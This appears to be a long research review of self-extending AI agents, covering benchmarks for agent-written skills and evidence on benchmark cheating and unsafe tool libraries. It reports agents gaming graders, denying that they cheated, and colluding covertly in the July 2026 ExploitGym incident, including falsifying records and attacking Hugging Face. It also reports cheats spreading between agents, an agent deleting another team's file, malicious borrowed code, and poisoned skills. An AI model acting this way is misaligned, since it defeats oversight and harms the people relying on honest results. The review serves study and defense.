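
| Method of writing skills | Code tasks | Document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| EvoSkill | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| SkillNet | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 12.2% | 22.9% |
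| SkillSeekers | 14.4% | 25.0% |

Only SkillSeekers did better on average than using no skills, and by less than two points. Of the 60 combinations of method, model and type of task, 23 did better than using no skills, 8 did the same and 29 did worse. The best result for documents was 31.2%, using EvoSkill with GPT-5, but the percentages imply there were only 64 document tasks, so this is a gain of five tasks. The table combines the two settings, so it doesn't show how much harder it is to write skills without knowing the task.

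A useful skill exists for every task kept in the benchmark, so the tasks themselves don't explain these results. While building the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues wrote a reference skill for each task, improved it using feedback from the test cases, and sent the task back for changes if it still couldn't be solved. The methods in the table had to write their skills without that feedback.

### Learning from a sequence of tasks

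*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that get feedback after each task. It groups 166 tasks into 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in a family follow the same steps, such as reading a document, calculating a figure and writing a report, but with different content. The agent starts each family with an empty library and solves the tasks in order of difficulty. The feedback describes what was missing or wrong, based on the automatic tests, and the agent can then add, revise or delete skills before the next task.

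Results for 6 of the 11 models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Without skills | With its own skills | Change in points | Tasks in which it used a stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | +8.4 | 45.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | +6.6 | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% | +6.0 | 72.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | +0.6 | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.0 | 53.0% |
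| GPT 5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | −6.0 | 84.9% |

The 11 models scored an average of 1.8 points higher with skills. Six improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 more tasks with skills, which is unlikely to be luck unless its results with and without skills differ on more than about 50 tasks. But this was the largest gain among the 11 models, so it probably includes some luck.

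A model can use its skills frequently without benefiting from them. GPT 5.3 Codex used its skills more than any other model, yet its performance fell the most. Zhao and colleagues think strong models combine their experience into one stable procedure, while weak ones collect fragments. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6 kept only about one skill per family, while Qwen-Coder-Next kept more than five and used them in just 12% of tasks. But GPT 5.3 Codex also kept about one per family, so a compact library isn't enough if the procedure in it is wrong.

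SkillFlow is a fair test in that the agent always faces a new task after updating its library, but it makes learning easier than in most jobs. The tasks in a family share their steps by design, the library never contains skills from other families, and the agent gets a description of its mistakes, which is more than most users would provide. For an agent that reviews contracts, the equivalent would be a lawyer checking every review and pointing out the missing footnotes. Because every family runs in one fixed order, the experiment can't show how much the results depend on that order.

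### Can revised skills beat human ones?

Zhang and colleagues give their system, SkillEvolver, a practice version of each SkillsBench task with different data and file names. Four agents attempt it using different strategies, and another agent compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill. Four new agents then use it on the practice task, and the system corrects the skill. Zhang's team uses the original task only for the final test. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on 83 tasks was 29.9% without skills, 43.6% with human-written skills, 48.2% after one round of SkillEvolver and 56.9% after two. Making and testing each skill cost about $4.

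Practice on one example can also teach a rule that is wrong for the actual task. In one case, the task was to fill in a California small claims form, but the system practiced on a medical form. It learned to leave a field blank if the description didn't mention it, which is sensible for the medical form. On the court form, some boxes should be marked "no" in that case. The agent passed all four attempts without the resulting skill and failed all five with it. The second round of practice used the same medical form and only reinforced the rule.

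In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also improve the instructions for improving skills. These instructions are themselves a skill. An agent follows them to revise the skill for each task and, before the main test, to revise the instructions themselves. It can create up to four new versions of the skill for each task, and a separate session reviews each one.

Tao and colleagues tested Skill∞ in October 2026 with GPT-6 Luna in Codex, on the same 83 tasks. The last two columns separate the five mathematics tasks from the rest:

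| Skills | All 83 tasks | Mathematics (5 tasks) | Other fields (78 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.0% | 46.2% |
| Self-written, without revision | 42.9% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| Human-written | 56.4% | 40.0% | 57.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% | 68.0% | 55.1% |
| Skill∞ with improved instructions | 60.7% | 92.0% | 58.7% |

Revision clearly helped. Skills written without it again did slightly worse than no skills, while Skill∞ gained 15 points. Its lead over human-written skills is less convincing, because most of it comes from five mathematics tasks. On the other 78, the lead is only 1.3 points. Skill∞ also beat human-written skills by 5.3 points with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 3.6 in another harness, OpenCode, so the lead may be real but small. SkillEvolver was 13 points ahead of human-written skills in Zhang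 and colleagues' test but two points behind in this one.

Skill∞ also had much more information than the people who wrote the curated skills, who had to write for a general class of problems. The agent could read the practice task's tests and reference solution. The practice tasks have the same structure and test format as the real ones, so the agent could find out what kind of result the real test would check. One of Skill∞'s skills includes the path of an input file, which would probably break SkillsBench's rules for human-written skills.

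The test tasks may also have influenced which skills the agent chose. The agent chose between versions of a skill partly by their scores on validation tasks, but Tao and colleagues don't explain which tasks they used for validation. Their data, from Zhang and colleagues, has only a practice version and the original of each task. If they used the originals, the agent chose its skills using scores on the same tasks that later tested them. It wouldn't have seen the answers, because the evaluation command returns only a score and whether the agent used the skill, but the result would still overestimate performance on new tasks. This could affect the small lead over human-written skills. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain over no skills, because SkillEvolver gained nine points in the same comparison without using the original tasks to choose.

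Both systems make one skill per task and test it on a closely related task. This setup resembles the situation of a company that reviews similar contracts every week and can provide a few with known answers. Neither experiment tests whether the skills help with other kinds of work, or what happens when they are all stored in one library.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

In most of these tests, the agent has only a few skills to choose from and nearly all of them are relevant. SkillBuffBench would measure how much an agent loses when it has to find the right one itself. Dong and colleagues plan to run each task without skills, with a skill chosen by a person, and with a whole library installed. If P is the average score in each condition:

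value of the skill = P(chosen by a person) − P(no skills)

loss from searching = P(chosen by a person) − P(whole library)

The planned experiments also include running every condition with and without memory from earlier successes, using 11 models in four harnesses. As of November 2026, the design had been published but no results had. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, too few to detect anything but a very large loss.

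Other studies suggest that the loss can be considerable. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that scores on SkillsBench fell steadily as agents had to do more of the selection themselves. When they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that included the right ones, Claude's score fell to 40.1% and Kimi's to 33.5%. *SkillNet* (2026) found a similar drop with a library of over 2,000 skills, especially on hard tasks. Models can also pick the wrong skill from smaller libraries. In an experiment described in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a model picked the right skill at least 96% of the time from a library of up to 32, but only 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. Organizing the skills into a hierarchy reduced the problem.

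Irrelevant skills can cancel out the gains from relevant ones. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks that involved looking up economic data. The agents solved 101 tasks without skills and 102 when the system retrieved the five most relevant skills for each task. With retrieval, they solved six more of the 150 tasks that had a matching skill in the library, but five fewer of the 210 that didn't. With all 50 skills loaded into the context at once, they solved only 41 tasks. Harnesses that at first show the model only skill names and descriptions avoid some of this interference, but the model's choice then depends on how well the descriptions distinguish the skills. Near-duplicates in a self-written library would make that choice harder.

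## Can a score be trusted when the agent can search the web and write code?

Most agent benchmarks check only the final result. On the GAIA question about the acne trial, an agent earns the point by answering 90. It earns the same point if it read the trial's record, copied the number from a published list of GAIA answers, called a saved tool that always returns 90, or tampered with the grading. Only reading the record requires the ability the question is meant to test.

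When an agent has only a few narrow tools, its developers decide what each one can reach, so the agent has few opportunities to do anything they didn't intend. An agent that writes its own tools can usually reach more of the web and the test machine, and it can save what it finds.

### Finding the answers online

The answers to GAIA's validation questions are public, so anyone can copy them to another website, where an agent searching for the wording of a question may find them. This could have raised Alita's score or those on Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page. Telling whether this happened takes a record of the pages the agent opened, not just its score. Princeton lets anyone download the records of its runs.

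*Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) measured this problem in search agents on three other benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset, with the correct answers, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell.

The effect on the total score depends on how many questions are affected and how well the agent would have done without help:

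inflation = share of questions affected × (accuracy with the answer − accuracy without it)

If an agent finds and copies leaked answers to 3% of the questions, and would otherwise get 40% of those questions right, its score is inflated by 0.03 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.8 percentage points. This is small compared with Alita's 20-point lead over Open Deep Research, but close to the 2.2 points that Yunjue Agent gained over the model alone on HLE. The model also had web search when tested alone, so leaked answers may have helped both scores.

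Self-made tools make leaks harder to prevent. If developers supply the only search tool, they can remove certain sites from its results. But an agent that writes its own page reader can request any address, so developers have to block those sites across the whole network connection. Alita looks for code on GitHub, where researchers often publish benchmarks and their solutions.

An agent may find a benchmark's answers without searching the web. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' version history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

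It isn't always obvious which searches count as cheating. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. By this definition, an agent may take the enrollment figure from any page about the trial but not from a list of benchmark answers, because someone with a new question could find such a page but would have no answer list.

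### Storing answers in a tool

A self-extending agent can also save an answer without intending to cheat. Suppose it writes a tool that looks up a trial's enrollment on a website that is sometimes slow. To keep the tool from crashing, the agent makes it return 90 when the lookup fails. The tool now gives the right answer to the GAIA question every time, but it gives a wrong answer for most other trials when the lookup fails. With predefined tools, this can happen only if the developers put the answer there.

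Lending such a tool to another agent would raise that agent's score. This makes the results from Alita's borrowed tools hard to interpret, because the developers tested the tools on the same questions Alita had been answering when it made them. Similarly, in an actual run, one SkillsBench skill listed every page element the test checked.

Researchers can search the code of each tool for the benchmark's answers. This works for an unusual name but not for a number like 90, which may appear in a program for many reasons. A better check is to run the tool on other inputs, such as a different trial. For a whole library, they can compare how much it helps on the questions the agent used to build it and on new ones of similar difficulty:

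most that stored answers can explain = gain on old questions − gain on new questions

If a library adds 12 points on the old questions and 4 on the new ones, stored answers can account for at most 8 of the 12 points. They may account for much less, since some tools suit the old questions better without containing their answers.

### Interfering with the scoring

An agent that can run programs may also be able to affect the program that grades it. Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks using BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent looks for ways to score without doing the tasks. BenchJack had to run each benchmark through its official program and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. It achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. GAIA was not in the audit, but several benchmarks from earlier sections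 were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The grader trusts results that the agent can alter |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | The grader trusts such results and shares an environment with the agent |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| SkillsBench | 88 | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| OSWorld | 369 | The grader trusts results that the agent can alter |

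The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The flaws that affect every task matter most, because an agent can use one trick to get a perfect score.

These results show that an agent could manipulate its own score, but not that Live-SWE-agent or any other agent has done so. BenchJack's developers designed it to search for weaknesses, while most agents are told to fix a bug or answer a question. The risk is greater for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which favor high-scoring versions of an agent when choosing which to modify next. If one version happened to find a way to inflate its own score, the system would be more likely to build on that version.

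Some benchmarks are also much easier to repair than others. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the flaws, BenchJack's original tricks mostly stopped working. But it found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round. To fix them, their designers would have to change where the grading takes place, which a patch to the existing code can't do.

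### How often do agents cheat?

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time. They cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they passed honestly in 26.1% of runs (0.415 × (1 − 0.371)). Some models searched for published solutions, and others found answers in the test setup's files. The honest rate may understate what the models can do, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out.

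An earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of similar tasks. In Kouremetis' test, cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs (41.5% − 26.1%), about 50 times NIST's rate. Differences in the models and their web access may explain some of the gap. NIST analyzed runs it had collected for other purposes and warned that its review could have missed cases.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Kouremetis' measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test setup. Four models cheated more often with an anti-cheating prompt, but this could be chance because each had only 23 runs per prompt.

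Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with an automated monitor reading each run. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

For more ordinary work, the best recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models and publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are the rates for nine of the models:

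| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

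These rates can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it wouldn't necessarily raise a score. The rates do show that a comparison between two tool-making agents could be badly distorted if one of them uses a model that cheats in half of its runs.

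### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known case of agents trying to beat a test took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves.

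Mistakes in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the scoring system would also read their records and reject any proof produced this way, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

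They were wrong about the scoring. As far as METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so a cheated result would have counted as a success. Scores from this test could also be too low, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

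The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual runs. They used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to do much of the reading, and their data omitted a small part of the activity. Most of the agents they investigated ran on an internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weak evidence about how that model usually behaves.

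### Cheats can spread through shared work

Agents that share a tool library also build on one another's work, and experiments suggest they copy cheats readily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. When agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

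Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. Most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to new problems. Even with the shared record now empty, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record.

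Vaid's agents shared records of submitted work, not libraries of tools, so the rates may differ for agents like Yunjue Agent. Cheats could spread more easily through shared tools, since an agent can call a tool without reading its code. The experiments also suggest that developers should be careful with notes about failed tools, because an agent could learn how to cheat from a note explaining why the system rejected a cheating tool.

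### What the remedies cost

Keeping the answers private is the simplest remedy, and it leaves the agent free to use the web. GAIA does this for its test set, and Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private. But outsiders then can't check the tests for mistakes. Repeated testing may also leak information about a private test. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses a finding from Anthropic that agents searching the web leave traces that later agents can find. This could happen if a website creates a public page for every search, for example.

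Blocking websites makes the test less realistic. Hugging Face hosts test answers, but it also hosts models and data that an agent might use to build a tool. Without GitHub, Alita would lose the step where it looks for existing code, so the test would measure a different agent. Researchers could instead block only the pages that contain test questions, but they would have to find those pages first, and new copies may appear.

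A stricter option is to cut off the web and give the agent a fixed collection of software packages. The agent can then build tools from these packages, but it can't search for unfamiliar libraries, and such searching is much of what Alita does. Each agent also needs a separate collection, because in the July incident the agents set up their message board in a shared package store, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

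Separating the scoring from the agent barely reduces the test's realism. For GAIA, the harness can send the agent's short answer to another machine and compare it with the correct answer there. This is harder when the result is a program, because the grader has to run the agent's code. It can do so on a fresh machine and check the results itself instead of trusting what the code reports. Separate scoring doesn't help if the agent copied the answer from a website.

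To tell whether a score can be trusted, someone has to read the records of the runs. When an agent uses a predefined search tool, the record shows the query and the results, but when it uses a tool it made itself, the record may show only a name such as "get_trial_enrollment" and the number 90. A useful record therefore has to include the code of every tool and every request it sends over the network. UK AISI treats its own results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Careful reading can also be expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 for each run it had a record of, though this also covered experiments.

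Records are useful only if the agent can't falsify them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases of deception in which no agent effectively erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. In the July incident, agents falsified entries in about 7% of the records. Those entries were small, obvious tests, and investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to edit the original records afterwards. The part of the harness that records commands and network requests should still run outside the environment the agent controls.

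Researchers can also plant shortcuts in a task and have a program detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with tasks from Terminal-Bench, so no person or other model has to read the record to identify an agent that took a shortcut. The agent keeps its normal tools, but the method detects only the shortcuts that the researchers thought to plant.

How much these remedies reduce a test's realism depends on when the agent builds its tools. An agent that keeps a library can use the open web while it works on practice tasks. Researchers can then freeze the library, check the tools for stored answers and run the test with a restricted connection. An agent like Alita, which looks for code after reading each question, needs the open web during the test itself. Trust in its results will therefore depend more on keeping the answers private and on having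 complete records of what its tools did.

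## What goes wrong in tools that agents write or borrow?

A tool can work correctly for weeks and still be dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to unpack an archive, a single file that bundles many others. The agent writes a short tool that extracts the contents into a chosen folder. The tool works, so the agent stores it. A month later, the agent runs the same code on an archive from an unknown sender. The sender is hostile and has given one of the files a name that points to a different folder. The tool writes the file there, perhaps over the computer's list of user accounts.

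In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues reported tests of this case and 24 others. They call the problem misevolution, meaning unintended harmful change that arises when an agent modifies itself. The agent introduces the fault during ordinary work, with no attack needed while it writes the archive tool, and the harm comes later.

### Flawed tools and careless use

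Each of the 25 cases has two tasks and targets a different kind of software weakness. The first task is harmless and gives the agent a reason to write a tool. The second is similar, but in this one the weakness matters. The researchers' agent followed Alita's design and saved the tools it wrote so that it could reuse them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely. If so, it also judged whether the fault lay in the stored tool or in how the agent used it.

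| Model | Unsafe cases, of 25 | Flawed tool | Careless use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 (76%) | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 (68%) | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 (68%) | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17 (68%) | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 (68%) | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 (60%) | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 (60%) | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 (56%) | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

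The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of over 76% for cases in which agents made and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities. That is GPT-4o's total, the worst of the eight, and it includes seven cases in which the tool itself was sound. Lin and colleagues repeat the 76% in their security analysis.

The archive tool is flawed because it doesn't check where each file will end up. Another flawed tool from the study decides whether a web address belongs to a trusted domain by checking how the address ends, so it accepts "malicious_example.com" as part of "example.com". Both tools would pass a test with normal inputs, so a tester would have to include a hostile archive or a lookalike address to find the faults.

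Testing a tool doesn't reveal careless use, because the tool works as its author intended. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a few cases that aren't among the 25. In one, an agent running on GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that finds columns of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, so it could remove them from a customer database. It later used the same tool on medical records. The tool left in postal codes and ages, which together can identify a patient.

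In another case, the agent had a tool that makes two folders identical, deleting any extra files. When a user asked it to update one database setting on a live system, the agent chose this tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. Rewriting the tool wouldn't help here, because the agent needs to compare what the tool does with what each new task requires.

### How reliable is the 65.5%?

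With 25 cases, the margin of error on a rate of 65.5% is about 19 points. The best and worst models are only five cases apart, so the experiment can't rank them. Averaging over the eight models doesn't help much, because they were all tested on the same 25 pairs of tasks.

The judge could also be wrong, and it was judging its own model among the eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest unsafe rate. To check the judge, people with expertise in AI safety assessed all 25 cases for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-235B. Shao and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

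κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. For GPT-4o, kappa was 0.72. If the human judges also called 76% of the cases unsafe, pₑ was 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635 and pₒ was about 0.90, so the AI and human judges agreed on 22 or 23 of the 25 cases. Kappa was slightly higher for Qwen3-235B, at 0.82. The judge was probably accurate enough to estimate the overall rate, but this check couldn't detect a bias in favor of Gemini.

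The design of the tasks affects the result more. The researchers wrote each second task to expose a weakness, so 65.5% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. In their prompt, they also encouraged the agent to make tools but didn't mention security. They promised a reward for helpful tools and $1,000,000 for a correct solution.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the danger comes from storing tools, because an agent that started the second task with an empty library might have written the same unsafe code again.

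### Malicious code in borrowed projects

Because Alita borrows code from GitHub, it can pick up other people's bugs and malicious code. To test this risk, Shao and colleagues used a language model to hide malicious code in eight popular projects, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They produced 371 altered versions, gave each one to six models as one long text, and asked the model to package the project as an MCP tool.

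On average, the six models accepted 97% of the 371 projects. Qwen3-235B refused the most, 27 (7.28%), and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one (0.27%).

This result partly reflects the prompt, which told the models to read mainly the readme (the file that introduces a project) and to use the code only for reference. Adding an instruction to assess the project's safety and refuse if it was unsafe raised refusals to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these two models could often detect a problem but rarely looked for one unless told to. The instruction helped Qwen2.5-72B noticeably less, perhaps because it is worse at analyzing code.

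Even with the warning, Qwen3-235B accepted about 115 of the malicious projects, and the true number may be higher. The researchers measured refusals indirectly, by asking a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the tool's maker had detected any security issue or included any security design. A model could therefore get credit for a refusal by adding an unrelated safety feature to a malicious tool. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many harmless projects a warned model would reject.

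Running a borrowed tool once is a poor check, because malicious code can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. A text-recognition tool could read a scanned contract correctly for Alita and still contain code that later sends contracts to a stranger.

### Do newer models do better?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran similar experiments with 11 newer models and published the results in February 2026. They again used 25 pairs of tasks and 371 malicious projects. For ten of the models, they also tested a warning to treat self-made tools, reused tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe. These are six of the ten:

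| Model | Unsafe reuse of a stored tool | With a warning | Malicious projects accepted | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 32% | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% | 44% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Average of all ten | 43.2% | 35.2% | 89.4% | 54.6% |

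The average for unsafe reuse is lower than the 65.5% in the earlier study, but Liu and colleagues counted a case only if the agent reused its stored tool and the outcome was unsafe, while the earlier figure covers any unsafe behavior in the second task. Liu and colleagues also report a rate of 0% for agents that had not yet built any tools, which is a weak baseline because an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one.

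The warning made a large difference to borrowed code for some models and almost none for others. It had much less effect on self-made tools, where the average fell by eight points, or two of the 25 cases. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted only 3.1% of the malicious projects with the warning but reused its own tools unsafely as often as before. This may be because malicious code in someone else's project is something definite to find, while the fault in the model's own archive tool is a missing check. A model that left out the check when it wrote the tool may also overlook it later.

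These results are not an independent replication, since both studies come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors. The acceptance rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 371, so the researchers probably left out some runs. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

More recent evidence comes from tools built for safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which agents write tools to detect dangerous actions and store those tools in a library. An AI judge checked the new tools for ten common kinds of vulnerability. On average, it found at least one in more than 20% of the first versions written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. For GPT-4o's tools for connected household and industrial devices, the rate was 50%. Over half of the tasks relied on tools the agents had written, so a flaw in one could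 affect many later decisions about what is safe.

### Why faults last once an agent stores them

An agent that stores its tools may run unsafe code no more often, on average, than one that writes new code each time. Suppose a model writes an unsafe archive tool one time in three, and the agent unpacks 900 archives in a year. If it writes new code for each archive, it will unpack about 300 of them unsafely. If it writes one tool and keeps it, there is a one-in-three chance that it will unpack all 900 unsafely, which also averages 300. With a stored tool, one correction makes every later use safe, but someone has to find the fault first.

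Lin and colleagues explain why agents often keep unsafe tools. Agents choose tools for their usefulness, and a tool with a security flaw can be just as useful as a safe one. It may even seem better, because security checks slow a tool down and sometimes make it reject a file the agent wants to open. If the system keeps whichever tool completes more tasks, it may keep the unsafe one.

They call the result a capability ratchet, meaning that an agent keeps gaining abilities but almost never loses any. This doesn't hold for every agent, since TroVE and Yunjue Agent both trim their libraries, though not to remove unsafe tools.

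Tools that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. An agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can send confidential contracts to the wrong person. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as a library grows. A library of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 97 tools that Yunjue Agent made for Humanity's Last Exam form 4,656 pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

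Finally, self-made tools often have no outside reviewer. A company that installs a commercial program can check who published it and whether others have reported problems. A self-made tool has no publisher except the agent that wrote it, and that agent may also decide whether the tool is safe.

These are arguments about incentives, but *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether faults stored in skills, rather than in single tools, cause harm later. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone makes a harmless request for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings again.

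The experiment consisted of 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In the first 18 tasks of each sequence, malicious requests alternated with related harmless ones in groups of three, and the agent could update its skills after each group. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session. The researchers deleted everything except the skill library between tasks. They had also run a comparison that the 25 archive-style cases lacked, checking that an agent without saved skills completed the harmless tasks safely. Any new harm on those tasks therefore had to come through the library.

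Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes) and several methods of learning skills. Every combination stored unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it made agents more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared methods only by performance on harmless tasks could therefore choose one that makes agents more dangerous.

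These results show that a skill library can turn one bad request into repeated harm, but they overstate how often this happens in normal use. Half of the learning-phase tasks were malicious, and the researchers built the malicious ones around patterns that had already caused trouble in preliminary tests. All four agents also ran on MiniMax-M2.7, so the study didn't test Claude Code or Codex with their usual models.

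### OpenClaw and Hermes

Lin and colleagues compared two widely used personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, in versions from around June 2026, both running on GPT-5. They prepared 40 test cases, ten for each of four kinds of harm: corrupting the agent's behavior, revealing confidential system information, making the service unavailable and exposing users' personal data. They ran each case three times and checked whether the harmful content ended up in the agent's permanent store.

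Hermes gains skills in two main ways. A user can install one from a shared collection, and a security scanner checks it. Hermes can also write its own, using a background process that reviews past conversations, and by default it doesn't scan these. All 40 harmful cases got through this automatic route. On the other route, the scanner blocked only one of the 40 and partly detected three others.

Lin and colleagues trace the gap to an assumption that skills the agent writes itself are safe. But Hermes writes those skills from conversations, documents and tool results, any of which may contain an attacker's material. When the model rewrites this material as a tidy, well-documented skill, the harmful part can become harder to recognize.

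The scanner's poor result also depends on what the researchers counted as harmful. In one case, a user mentioned stress at work in confidence, and Hermes created a skill that looks for signs of the user's state of mind in later messages. That is a serious privacy problem, but a scanner for malicious programs would not normally flag anything in the code.

OpenClaw stored none of the 40 cases automatically. It queued each proposed change for the user to approve. This is a strong result for the design, but the test didn't measure whether users would approve the changes. A person who receives several proposals a day may approve them without reading the code, especially if the description looks reasonable.

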